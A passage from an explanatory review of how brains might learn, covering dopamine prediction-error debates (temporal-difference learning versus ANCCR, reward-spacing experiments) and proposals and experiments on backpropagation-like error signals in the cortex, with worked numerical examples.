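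Odour A led to water just as often as before in every group. In the two groups given extra water, the chance of water without odour A was also the same, at 50%, and A now came before only half of all rewards. Measures of the association between A and water, whether calculated forwards from A or backwards from the water, are therefore the same in both groups. But the mice given free water licked less at odour A, and their dopamine response to it dropped sharply, while the mice whose extra water was announced kept licking, and their dopamine response fell only a little.

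Temporal-difference learning can explain this because it treats the response to odour A as the increase in value when the odour arrives. For example, if the value rises from 0 to 0.75 and free water then raises the value of waiting to 0.3, the increase shrinks to 0.45. Announced water need not have this effect, since the model can attribute the water to odour C. Whether a model predicts this difference between the groups depends on its states. A model with no states between trials predicts no change in either group, and one that perfectly tracks the time since the last trial predicts a drop in both.

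The theory is hard to refute because researchers can choose the states. Qian and colleagues partly address this problem by using temporal-difference errors to train a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. The network developed states much like those in their best hand-built model. A commentary in the same journal, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concludes that dopamine signals errors relative to what the animal thinks is happening. That seems fair, but the formula then predicts little until someone works out what the animal thinks.

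### Ten times fewer rewards, the same learning

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from the same laboratory as ANCCR, concerns the size of the correction. The researchers played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone and gave them sugar water about a second later. Some groups waited longer between trials than others. The researchers counted how many pairings of tone and reward a mouse needed before it licked in anticipation.

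| Wait between trials | Pairings needed | Pairings × wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

For waits of up to ten minutes between pairings, the total time to learn was the same within the margin of error, so mice that waited ten minutes needed about a tenth as many pairings as mice that waited one minute. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 36 pairings in the one-minute group and 3.6 in the ten-minute group. The rule did not hold for waits of an hour, where it predicted learning in 1.3 pairings.

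Researchers have known since the late 1970s that spacing speeds up learning. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* describes an older rule, in which the number of rewards an animal needs depends on the time between rewards divided by the length of the cue. For example, *Information, certainty, and learning* says that a 10-second cue every 100 seconds should take as many pairings as a 100-second cue every 1,000 seconds. But this rule does not predict what Burke and colleagues found when only half of the tones in the one-minute schedule led to a reward. The mice learned after 45 rewards instead of 94, so each reward counted about twice as much. When only one tone in ten led to a reward, dopamine responses to the tone appeared after a median of five rewards, about as few as in the ten-minute group.

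Control mice that got only six trials a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per trial as those that got fifty, so having fewer rewards in a day did not explain the faster learning with ten-minute waits. Leaving such mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after their last trial did not speed up their learning. Distracting tones during the ten-minute waits did not slow learning.

These results are a serious problem for a rule with a fixed learning rate. If each pairing moves the cue's value 1% of the remaining way to its final level, the value reaches half that level after 69 pairings, regardless of the time between them. That takes about an hour with a pairing every minute and more than eleven hours with one every ten minutes. To match the mice, the rule would need a learning rate about ten times as high when pairings are ten minutes apart. A model in which the value of the waiting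 period falls during long waits produces somewhat larger errors at the cue, but Burke and colleagues could not find settings that brought it close to the data.

In ANCCR, the learning rate per reward is higher when rewards are rarer. The model updates $p(c|r)$ only at rewards but tracks the overall rates of cues and rewards continuously, and Bayes' rule makes sense only if all these estimates cover the same period. If that period is one hour and a reward comes every minute, each reward is one of 60, so the learning rate should be about 1/60. With a reward every ten minutes, it should be about 1/6.

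The defence in The Transmitter predates this result, but its argument that the temporal-difference formula does not fix the learning rate $\eta$ still applies. Burke and colleagues tried a version whose learning rate rises with the time between rewards. It fitted the behaviour far better than the standard version and almost as well as ANCCR, though it did not reproduce the final size of the dopamine responses. They call this change ad hoc because temporal-difference learning makes corrections at every moment, which gives no reason to scale them by the time between rewards. That is a fair criticism of the explanation, but the improved fit shows that the learning curves are mostly evidence against a fixed learning rate and much weaker evidence against the prediction error.

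Another possible reply is that mice mentally replay each pairing while they wait, so a long wait contains many hidden trials. Burke and colleagues answer that the far more frequent distracting tones should then have crowded out the rewarded ones. They add that if the brain mainly replays rewarded experiences, the theory becomes much like ANCCR.

Their most direct evidence against dopamine signaling a prediction error comes from missed rewards. In the table at the start of this section, the cue's value determines both the burst at the cue and the dip when the reward fails to come, so the two should grow together. In the mice rewarded half the time, the response to the cue appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials and the dip only after about 107. The standard model cannot explain this delay. The researchers acknowledge that a model could explain it by learning first that a reward is coming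 and later when it will come.

Some of this disagreement may be narrower than it looks, because Campbell and colleagues studied how a circuit computes an error, while the spacing result concerns how much a synapse changes in response. Vijay Namboodiri, whose laboratory developed ANCCR, told Mesa that the circuit does not "totally rule out" his model, since ANCCR also involves a difference in value between successive states. Naoshige Uchida, whose group found the circuit, said that mechanisms other than temporal-difference learning also support reward learning. Burke and colleagues suspect that practising a skill does depend on repetition, because it requires fine distinctions between sensations or movements.

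### More than one value

Both theories treat dopamine as a signal for learning, but Bakhurin and colleagues (2025) argue that it drives performance, with dopamine neurons firing according to the force an animal exerts. Training changes how an animal moves towards a reward, so a signal for movement could look like a signal for surprise. Some of Campbell and colleagues' results are hard to explain by movement alone. The dopamine responses to the odour developed even in mice whose movements did not detectably change. And when the drug silenced the nucleus accumbens, mouth movements increased for both predicted and unpredicted water, but dopamine increased only for the predicted water. Dopamine could contribute to both learning and performance, as Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) propose in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*.

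As a teaching signal, dopamine may carry more than errors about value. If a rat expects chocolate milk and gets vanilla milk that it likes just as much, the value error is zero, although the prediction was wrong. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (Kahnt and Schoenbaum, 2025) reviews evidence that dopamine also helps animals learn about such features of a reward. This view fits the results from one of Burke and colleagues' control groups, in which mice got chocolate milk twice during each ten-minute wait for sugar water. They learned the tone after 12 pairings, rather than the roughly 27 expected if all rewards counted alike, so their brains mostly tracked the two drinks separately.

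Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) describe a dopamine signal in the tail (rear) of the striatum that represents an error about actions. It reflects how far the animal's action differs from the one it usually takes in that situation, regardless of reward. This signal strengthens whatever the animal keeps doing, so it can build habits. It could not find the rewarding action by itself, so it has to work alongside a reward signal.

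Some dopamine neurons respond more to immediate rewards and others to delayed ones, and some encode more optimistic predictions than others, according to Neuroscience News' *Dopamine Neurons Map Future Rewards, Not Just Past Ones*. Together, these neurons could represent a range of possible outcomes. Consistent with this, *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* reports that neurons in the mouse striatum encode a reward's variability as well as its average size. Destroying the dopamine inputs disrupted the encoding of variability but not of the average.

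Learning from a single broadcast reward is noisy. Using several error signals reduces the noise, but researchers have so far found far fewer signals than there are neurons to train.

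## How the cortex might tell each neuron what to change

Backpropagation gives every neuron its own error. Theorists call such neuron-specific feedback a vectorised teaching signal. The neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, is the obvious place to look for one. It has many areas between the senses and the muscles, and the neurons in them, like hidden units, have no outside target.

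### What literal backpropagation would need

To find the error for hidden unit B in the staircase lamp network, a computer looks up the weight of B's connection to the output. In a brain, that weight would be the strength of a synapse, which carries signals only from B to the output neuron. The error would have to return along a second connection of the same strength, and the two would have to stay equal as learning changed them. This is called the weight transport problem.

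The separate forward and backward phases are another obstacle. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (Galloni, Peddada and colleagues, 2025) points out that neurons in a brain send and receive signals in both directions all the time, so errors could get mixed up with sensory activity.

Finally, errors can be positive or negative, like the −1 that unit A received and the +1 that unit B received, but a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes. Gradient descent can also turn a positive weight negative, whereas a real neuron typically either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them.

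### Random return connections

The return weights turn out not to need an exact match. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* shows that fixed return weights $R$ can train a network as long as, on average,

$$\mathbf{e}^{\top} W R\,\mathbf{e} > 0$$

where $\mathbf{e}$ is the list of output errors and $W$ holds the forward weights. In the lamp network, the correct return weights are 1 for A and −1 for B. Suppose they are 0.5 and 0.3 instead. With an output error of −1, A receives −0.5 and B receives −0.3, which has the wrong sign, because B should have been more active. But if both units change their activity by these amounts, the output changes by 1 × (−0.5) + (−1) × (−0.3) = −0.2, which is still an improvement.

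With return weights of 0.3 and 0.5, the output would move the wrong way, at least at first. The method still works because the forward weights gradually align with the return weights. If a hidden unit's return weight is positive, training makes the unit more active on inputs that leave the output too low and less active on inputs that leave it too high, so its activity correlates with the error. The delta rule at the output multiplies the activity by the error, so the unit's forward weight drifts upwards, towards matching the return weight's positive sign.

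*Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* reports that this works well in shallow networks but gets worse with depth. Zipser and Rumelhart had earlier proposed changing each forward connection and its return partner by the same amount, which keeps the two equal only if they start out equal. EBRAINS's *From brains to AI* describes a more recent suggestion, that the brain learns the return weights from its own noise. A neuron's random fluctuations affect the neurons it drives in proportion to the forward weight, so a return synapse could in principle estimate that weight from the resulting correlation. All these proposals address only weight transport and leave the problems of phases and signs unsolved.

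### Neurons that represent errors

In predictive coding, each brain area predicts the activity of a neighbouring area. Some neurons represent the brain's current interpretation of the world, and others, called error neurons, respond to the difference between the predicted and actual activity. The error neurons' output changes the interpretation, and each synapse changes in proportion to the error times the activity of its input.

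Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) explain in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* that once the activity has settled, errors spread through the network in the same pattern as in backpropagation. The weight changes differ from backpropagation's because the activity shifts while settling, but they become identical if the learning rule uses the activity from before the shift.

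Max and colleagues built a version with fewer unrealistic features. Neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex represent errors, neurons in layer 5 represent the interpretation, and the connections between areas follow measurements from the macaque visual cortex. The model doesn't need to alternate between phases. But its error neurons have a linear output, which can go below zero. A real neuron could signal a negative error only by firing below its resting rate, unless a second set of neurons represented negative errors.

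The main evidence for error neurons is that cells in layers 2 and 3 respond to mismatches between expected and actual stimuli, and Max and colleagues cite such responses from many cortical areas. O'Reilly is unconvinced, arguing that cortical neurons are too densely interconnected to keep errors and interpretations in separate channels, and that recordings show no such segregation. In the standard version of predictive coding, only errors travel up to higher areas, but those areas clearly represent the stimulus itself. A weaker response to an expected stimulus could also come from ordinary adaptation, in which neurons respond less to continued stimulation. The existence of mismatch responses doesn't yet show that other neurons use them to learn.

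### Errors inside a single neuron

A pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, has two sets of dendrites. Those near the cell body mostly receive signals from the senses. A long apical dendrite reaches towards the surface of the cortex, where its branches receive signals from higher areas. One neuron could therefore handle both kinds of signal at once in different places.

In Galloni and colleagues' model, the apical dendrite computes an error by subtraction:

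1. While the network responds to a stimulus, higher areas excite the dendrite. Local inhibitory neurons learn to cancel this excitation exactly, so the dendrite's total input is zero.
2. The correct answer then pushes the output neurons towards their targets, which changes the signals that they send back.
3. The inhibition has not adjusted to this change. If the excitation rises from 5 to 7 while inhibition stays at 5, the dendrite is left with +2. If it falls to 4, the dendrite is left with −1.
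4. The difference sets the direction and size of the changes at the neuron's other synapses. It also pushes the neuron's own activity up or down, which passes the error on to the next layer down.

Excitation can be stronger or weaker than inhibition, so the sign problem disappears. The simulations still present the stimulus before the answer, but the neurons never switch to a special mode for sending errors. The model learned to classify handwritten digits, and it still worked when the return connections started with their own random weights and learned separately. When Galloni and colleagues used a Hebbian rule without feedback from higher layers, many neurons came to respond to something like the average image of a digit, and classification was poor.

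The cancellation is the part of the model most likely to fail. When the researchers left the connections onto the inhibitory neurons at random values, the inhibition no longer cancelled the feedback and the network classified less accurately. Max and colleagues object that two earlier models of this type need inhibitory neurons to copy the activity of pyramidal neurons exactly. They also report that models with dendritic errors failed to scale beyond two cortical areas in their simulations.

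### Errors as changes over time

O'Reilly's theory needs neither error neurons nor a separate compartment. The error is the difference between a neuron's activity at two moments. First the network settles into a prediction. Then the actual outcome arrives and changes the activity of some neurons, and this change spreads to the rest through connections that run in both directions. If $x$ is the sending neuron's activity and $y$ the receiving neuron's, with − for the prediction and + for the outcome, the synapse changes by

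$$\Delta w = x^+y^+ - x^-y^-$$

If the sending neuron stays at 1 while the receiving neuron goes from 0.4 (the prediction) to 0.7 (the outcome), the synapse strengthens by 0.3. When the sending neuron's activity is steady, this is the delta rule with the outcome as the target, so the synapse doesn't change if the prediction was right.

Errors can have either sign because a rise in activity is a positive error and a fall is a negative one. The theory keeps the two phases but attributes them to the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, a relay structure beneath the cortex. Many ordinary inputs from higher areas produce a prediction there. A few very strong inputs from lower areas then fire in bursts and impose the outcome, with a full cycle taking about 200 milliseconds. The formula stays the same if sender and receiver swap places, so two neurons connected in both directions would change both synapses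 equally. Return weights that already match the forward weights would therefore continue to match, but, as with Zipser and Rumelhart's idea, the formula does not make them match in the first place.

Movement and speech raise a further problem because an error may depend on earlier activity. The standard solution in AI is to store the network's whole history and work backwards through it. The theory that EBRAINS describes approximates this in real time, using cortical neurons' ability to anticipate their own near-future output.

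### Changing the activity first

These proposals are all attempts to approximate backpropagation. Song, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024) that the brain learns differently and, in many situations, better. Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the activity changes as a result. In their proposal, called prospective configuration, the neurons first settle into the activity that would have given the right answer, and then the weights change to make that activity more likely next time.

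In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. The bear should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell. Suppose the sight of the river drives one hidden neuron, which drives a sound neuron and a smell neuron, and all three weights are 1. Both predictions are then 1, but the targets are 0 for sound and 1 for smell.

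Backpropagation sends an error of −1 to the hidden neuron. With a learning rate of 0.1, it lowers both the weight into the hidden neuron and the weight from the hidden neuron to the sound neuron to 0.9. The smell prediction also depends on the hidden neuron, so it drops too.

Prospective configuration holds the outputs at their targets and lets the hidden activity $h$ settle at $2/3$, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors, $(h-1)^2 + (0-h)^2 + (1-h)^2$. At this level the smell neuron would be too quiet by 1/3, so its weight goes up and makes up for most of the loss.

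| | Sound | Smell |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before learning | 1 | 1 |
| Target | 0 | 1 |
| After one backpropagation update | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| After one prospective update | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Backpropagation improved the sound prediction more, but prospective configuration would match it with a larger learning rate. How much the smell prediction worsens relative to that improvement matters more. For each unit of improvement in the sound prediction, the smell prediction worsens by about half a unit with backpropagation and about a sixth of a unit with prospective configuration.

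Song and colleagues found that predictive coding networks behave this way naturally. Earlier theorists had made such networks approximate backpropagation by keeping the outcome signal extremely weak or brief, so that activity hardly changed before the weights did. Without that restriction, the networks learned faster than backpropagation in a 15-layer image classifier when each method used its best learning rate. They also did better when the weights changed after every experience, as an animal's presumably do. Averaging over a batch of examples, as AI training usually does, removes some of this advantage. The network also has to settle before each update, which takes time. Song and colleagues report that the principle also explains results from several experiments on human and animal learning that backpropagation does not explain.

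In the conference poster *Biological evidence that the cortex does not implement backpropagation*, de Haan (2024) compared simulated networks with recordings from the cortex. Networks in which feedback specifies the activity a neuron should have, a principle related to prospective configuration, matched the recordings, while networks trained with backpropagation did not. This mismatch is evidence against backpropagation only if the simulated neurons are realistic enough to rule out the rest of the model as the cause.

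### Opposite signals in neighbouring neurons

It is hard to find a vectorised teaching signal in an animal because nobody knows what any given neuron ought to change. When a mouse learns to press a lever, for example, researchers can't tell which of its neurons should have been more active. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing which neurons would control the outcome. *Nature* published the study in February 2026. The detailed numbers here come from the January 2025 preprint, but MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* (2026) describes the same design and main results for the published version.

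The researchers picked 8 or 10 pyramidal neurons in each mouse's retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain, and divided them at random into two equal groups. Activity in one group, called P+, rotated a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the other, called P−, rotated it away. The mouse saw the pattern and got a drop of sugar water for bringing it to the target within 28 seconds. The researchers set the target so that the neurons' ordinary activity would bring the pattern to it in half the trials.

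Six mice trained for 14 days. They succeeded in 63% of trials over the first eight days and 80% over the last six. They improved mainly by reducing the activity of the P− neurons, while P+ activity stayed about the same. The two groups were intermingled, so a general rise or fall in the area's activity could not have solved the task.

The researchers looked for a teaching signal by measuring calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, at two points on each neuron, one near the cell body and one far out along the apical dendrite. The two points nearly always lit up together, but their relative brightness varied. For each neuron, they fitted a line that predicted the dendrite's brightness from the cell body's, then measured how much brighter or dimmer the dendrite was than predicted. This difference is the part of the dendritic signal that the cell body's signal doesn't explain.

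The difference carried some information about the task. From its pattern across neurons, a computer program could distinguish rewarded from unrewarded trials 63% of the time after the outcome and 57% of the time just before it, where chance is about 50%. Francioni and colleagues then divided the task into two-second windows in which the error (the distance from the target) was either falling or rising. A single broadcast signal should affect both groups of neurons alike. The dendrites instead showed opposite patterns, as this table of average differences shows, in standard deviations:

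| | P+ dendrites | P− dendrites |
|---|---|---|
| Error falling | 0.005 | −0.14 |
| Error rising | −0.10 | 0.05 |

The effect is small, about 0.15 standard deviations between the groups, but it appeared in all six mice.

Another explanation is that this pattern arises without feedback. P+ activity reduces the error by design, so anything that accompanies strong activity in a neuron will go with falling error in one group and rising error in the other. The researchers measured the dendrite relative to the cell body to prevent this, and the pattern held when they included only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both kinds of window. That makes this explanation less likely, but Francioni and colleagues leave open whether the signal is an instruction to change synapses or part of how the mouse controls the display from moment to moment.

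The signals also followed changes in the error rather than the error itself. In backpropagation, a P+ neuron should get a signal to increase its activity whenever the display is off target, whether the display is turning toward the target or away from it. Instead, signals in P+ dendrites were relatively strong when the error was shrinking and weak when it was growing. This looks more like a neuron-specific evaluation of whether performance is improving than a correction. Francioni and colleagues suggest that their results could also fit target propagation, in which feedback gives each neuron a target level of activity.

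To test whether learning needs these signals, the researchers trained a second set of mice while using light to activate inhibitory neurons in the top layer of the cortex, which suppress apical dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared, and the success rate in the last six days was 56%, not reliably above chance. But the light also cut activity at the cell bodies to about a fifth of its normal level. The team recalibrated the display so that the task was no harder to solve by luck, but the mice still had much less activity to learn with. The experiment therefore shows that learning depends on this part of the circuit, but not that the mice failed to learn because they lost the teaching signal.

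The neurons were connected to the display through the researchers' computer, so no return path in the brain could have copied the weights of that connection. The mouse's brain had to learn each neuron's effect from what the mouse saw, perhaps by correlating the neuron's activity with the movement of the pattern. The chosen neurons controlled the display directly, like the output units of a network. No one has yet tested whether the cortex can also work out errors for neurons several steps from the outcome, the problem backpropagation solves.

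### A synapse that responds to change

O'Reilly's theory predicts that a synapse will strengthen if the activity on both sides of it rises within a fifth of a second, and weaken if that activity falls. Steady activity should have no effect, however strong. Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026) tested this in slices of mouse hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories. O'Reilly co-wrote their preprint, *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*.

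The team stimulated the incoming fibres at 25 or 50 pulses per second and injected a correspondingly weaker or stronger current into the receiving neuron. Each stimulation lasted 200 milliseconds, and the level could change halfway through. Half an hour after ten repetitions, they measured the strength of the synapses relative to their starting level. To compare the rules, we count low activity as 1 and high activity as 2 on both sides of the synapse. The middle columns show the result of O'Reilly's formula and the total joint activity, which a simple Hebbian rule would follow.

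| First half → second half | O'Reilly's rule | Total joint activity | Measured strength (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low → high | +3 | 5 | 1.42 ± 0.15 |
| High → low | −3 | 5 | 0.73 ± 0.10 |
| Low → low | 0 | 2 | 1.12 ± 0.15 |
| High → high | 0 | 8 | 1.09 ± 0.08 |

The ± figures are standard errors, with 11 to 18 neurons per row. The strongest result is the contrast between the first two rows, where the same amount of activity strengthened the synapses in one order and weakened them in the other, so total activity can't explain the difference. The lack of change under steady high activity is also a problem for the Hebbian rule, which predicts the most strengthening there. But the gap between that row and the first is only about two standard errors, and the steady low result is too uncertain to rule out a sizeable change. The receiving neurons also often fired less than intended, so their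 "levels" refer to injected current rather than spiking.

Jang and colleagues suggest that two enzymes compete at the synapse, a fast one that strengthens it and a slow one that weakens it. When activity rises, the fast enzyme outpaces the slow one, and when activity falls, the slow enzyme still reflects the earlier, higher level. This competition would automatically compute the difference between earlier and later activity, but nobody has yet shown that the enzymes differ in speed as proposed.

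The preprint overstates its results when it presents them as critical support for the view that the neocortex learns by backpropagation. The slices came from the hippocampus of mice about two and a half weeks old. Synapses in the two regions may share much of their chemistry, so it is reasonable to expect something similar in the cortex, but this needs to be tested. More importantly, a slice contains no prediction and no outcome. The experimenters imposed both levels of activity, so the experiment cannot show that cortical circuits produce such changes at the right moments, or that a change in a neuron's activity reflects its share of an error. It does show that a synapse can respond to a difference in activity over time, which O'Reilly's theory requires.

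### Gradients in the wrong order

In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel and colleagues looked for backpropagation in the whole human brain. They showed images to eight vision models, calculated the gradients at each layer, and tested whether these could predict the brain responses of people who had seen the same images. The responses came from two public datasets, one of brain scans from eight people, which show where activity occurs, and one of magnetic recordings from four people, which show when it occurs.

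The gradients predicted brain responses, including parts that the models' forward activity missed, mostly in higher visual areas and at later times, between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after an image appeared. But the order of these effects did not match backpropagation, which makes the result less encouraging for that theory.

As expected, the forward activity of early layers matched early visual areas, and that of later layers matched higher areas at later times. If the brain computed gradients in the same way, each layer's gradients should match the same areas as its forward activity, but in the opposite order in time, starting at the top. Instead, the gradients of later layers best matched early visual areas, and those of earlier layers best matched higher areas. All the layers' gradients also matched best at the same moment, which was when the last layer's forward activity matched best.

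How much this counts against backpropagation depends on what the brain was doing. The participants were looking at pictures and did not have to learn from any particular error. The models' gradients also come from the models' own losses, so a brain that ran backpropagation on a different loss would produce different errors. The spatial reversal is also statistically weak, with a correlation of −0.27 between an area's distance from the first visual area and its best-matching layer.

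The result is still evidence against the literal version, in which error signals travel back down through the visual areas after each image. It provides little evidence for or against O'Reilly's version, which has no separate error activity for a scanner to detect, or dendritic errors, which may be invisible at this scale.

So the human recordings do not contradict the experiments in mice. Francioni and colleagues provide the best evidence that feedback in the cortex differs from neuron to neuron, and theirs is the only one of the three studies in which an animal was learning. Their result can't simply be combined with that of the slice experiment, because the activity of a synapse changed within a fifth of a second in the slices, while the error of a whole task changed over two seconds in the mice. Neither experiment shows an error passing from one cortical area to the one below it, which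 is the part of backpropagation missing from the human recordings.

### More than one rule

The cortex may not have a single learning rule. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) trained mice to fear a sound and recorded from neurons in the auditory cortex. Responses to the sound grew in the branches at the top of the apical dendrite but not in the dendrites near the cell body, and the neurons fired more as a result. Learning can therefore change one part of a neuron without changing another. The two parts might follow different rules, but a single rule would have the same effect if only the upper branches received the signals that trigger it.

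The clearest departure from gradual learning is in the hippocampus, where a neuron called a place cell fires when the animal is in a particular spot. A place cell can acquire its spot in a single visit, triggered by a plateau potential, which is a long-lasting electrical event in the outer dendrites. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes how a single plateau can strengthen inputs that were active seconds before or after it, even if the receiving neuron doesn't fire at the same time. This rule spans several seconds, compared with two tenths of a second for the rule from the slice experiment, and it makes a large change at once.

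This resembles the three-factor rule, except that the plateau occurs in an individual neuron rather than being broadcast. The plateau might also carry information about what the animal needs to learn. According to Jang and colleagues, the inputs that trigger plateaus can represent cues that predict reward, which would explain why so many place cells respond to rewarded locations.

Theorists disagree about how plateau-driven plasticity relates to error-driven learning. Galloni and colleagues treat it as a possible mechanism for error-driven learning, since a plateau can weaken synapses as well as strengthen them. O'Reilly thinks it is a separate system that quickly and temporarily adjusts a region's output to current needs, while slower error-driven learning builds lasting representations. Experiments have found similar plasticity in layer 5 of the neocortex, although what triggers it there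 is unclear. In the hippocampus, plateau-driven plasticity occurs at the same type of synapse that Jang and colleagues stimulated, so one type of synapse seems able to follow at least two learning rules, depending on its neuron's pattern of activity.

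## How much of the process is shared

Brains may follow several learning rules, but every rule that improves performance in small steps has something in common with gradient descent. This follows from geometry and does not depend on how neurons carry out the rule.

### Why any improving rule points downhill

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss and $\Delta w$ the list of changes to all the weights. For a small enough step, the loss changes by

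$$\Delta L \approx g\cdot\Delta w = -|g|\,|\Delta w|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the change and the steepest way down. The loss falls only if $\cos\theta$ is positive, so $\theta$ must be less than 90 degrees. Any small change that improves performance therefore points partly along the downhill gradient.

Richards and Kording (2023) build on this argument in *The study of plasticity has always been about gradients*. Neuroscientists have always wanted to know how a change at a synapse could help the animal. Richards and Kording answer that the change helps when it correlates with the gradient of some measure of performance. On this view, neuroscientists studying plasticity have been looking for ways to estimate gradients all along.

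Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) go further in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix $M$ before taking the step, so that $\Delta w = -Mg$. The matrix can stretch and tilt the step but cannot turn it uphill. They show that a broad class of improving rules can be rewritten in this form. For a single step, the construction takes one line. If $u = -\Delta w$, one suitable matrix is

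$$M = \frac{uu^\top}{u^\top g} + I - \frac{gg^\top}{g^\top g}$$

Multiplying it by $g$ gives $u + g - g = u$, as required. But this recipe uses the same update that the matrix is supposed to explain. Someone who already knows how the synapses changed can always find such an $M$, so finding one doesn't help predict how they will change next. The rewriting would be informative if one simple matrix worked for many steps in a row.

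The condition on the angle is also very easy to meet. An update 89 degrees away from the downhill direction meets it, although it lowers the loss by only 1.7% as much as a gradient step of the same length. That is still much better than chance in a large network. With a million weights, a random change typically has a cosine of about 0.001 with the downhill direction, which is within a tenth of a degree of a right angle. Half of all random changes are less than 90 degrees from downhill, so a process that tries random changes and keeps those that lower the loss also meets the condition.

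In this sense, "the brain follows the gradient" means little more than "the brain improves gradually". This description doesn't cover all learning, because the straight-line approximation can fail for large changes, such as when a place cell becomes tuned to a location in a single visit. Algorithms differ in how closely and reliably their updates follow the gradient, which has to be measured.

### How one rule can look like another

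Watching how synapses change and seeing which learning rule fits can mislead. *Emergence of Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Non-Local Learners* (Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin, 2025) shows why with an argument about weight decay, a common addition to AI training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.

Suppose a linear unit has one input, fixed at 1, and a target of 1. The delta rule raises the weight $w$ in proportion to the error, $1-w$. If decay lowers the weight in proportion to $0.1w$, the two balance when $w$ is about 0.91. The weight then stays the same because decay cancels the small upward push that the delta rule still gives it on every trial. Hebb's rule, which multiplies input by output, would also push the weight up. An experimenter who saw only the upward push, with both sides of the synapse active, would probably call the synapse Hebbian, even though the push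 came from a rule that corrects errors.

The same balance occurs in larger networks. Hebbian changes make weights grow and decay makes them shrink, so any rule that keeps weights from decaying away must, on average, partly resemble a Hebbian rule. Koplow and colleagues measured this resemblance at the end of training as a cosine, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

| Learning rule | Network | No decay | Strong decay |
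|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Small standard network | −0.10 | 0.59 |
| Gradient descent | Transformer | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Random signal | Small standard network | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Random signal | Transformer | 0.00 | 0.09 |

A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. The random signal came from a separate untrained network, and its sign was chosen only to keep the weights from collapsing or exploding, so there was nothing to learn from it. Adding noise to the weights had the opposite effect, making gradient descent look anti-Hebbian, as if joint activity weakened connections.

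Koplow and colleagues conclude that Hebbian plasticity in the brain is not evidence against gradient descent, which seems right. They also suggest that the brain may be using a non-Hebbian rule, but this is harder to support, because a rule driven by a random signal learns nothing and can still look Hebbian. Hebbian plasticity is therefore not evidence for gradient descent either. The effect also appears only near the end of training, and in larger networks some layers became more anti-Hebbian as decay increased.

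Conversely, a simple local rule can end up following a gradient. *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines* (Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio, 2025) describes a neuron that receives an input signal and an error signal at different times. Each synapse changes in proportion to its own input at one time multiplied by the neuron's activity at the other, and it also decays. Once the synapses carrying the error signal have settled, the signal they deliver is proportional to a gradient. Its sign may be wrong, in which case the neuron makes the error worse, so learning also requires the sign to be consistent across neurons.

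Ziyin and colleagues simulated 100 networks, each with four hidden layers and some connections deleted at random. The networks' updates came to align with the true gradient. They argue that gradient computation "may be extremely easy and common in nature". The evidence so far comes from mathematics and simulation, and their circuits still need some neuron to receive an error.

### A test for error-based and reward-based rules

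Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, describe rapid growth in theoretical work with relatively little experimental confirmation. One proposal for testing the theories uses a brain-machine interface like the one in Francioni and colleagues' experiment, but with a cursor instead of a striped pattern. The experimenter chooses how the computer translates neural activity into the cursor's movement.

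In *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022) start from the fact that an error-based learning rule needs an estimate of how each neuron affects the cursor, while a reward-based rule does not. If the experimenter suddenly changes how neural activity moves the cursor, that estimate will be partly wrong, and error-based learning will push the neurons in a skewed direction. A reward-based rule correlates random variations in activity with reward, so its changes are noisy but follow the true gradient on average.

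For example, suppose the new translation uses only neuron A, while the brain's old estimate gives A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.8. When the cursor falls short by 1, the error-based rule pushes A up by 0.6 and B up by 0.8, although B no longer affects the cursor. The reward-based rule pushes A up by 1 on average and leaves B unchanged. A rise in B's activity would therefore be evidence for the error-based rule.

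Portes and colleagues tried this on simulated recurrent networks:

1. The network learns to move a cursor to one of four targets.
2. The experimenter changes the translation, and the network learns the task again.
3. From recordings early and late in relearning, the experimenter works out how the activity at one moment leads to the activity at the next, and how this has changed.
4. The experimenter compares the change with what each rule predicts.

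The comparison identified the rule that had trained the network, using only measurements a neuroscientist could plausibly make. The comparison works less well as the brain's estimate improves, because an error-based rule with a perfect estimate also follows the true gradient. Random variations in real neurons are correlated, which skews reward-based learning too, so the prediction has to account for their measured pattern.

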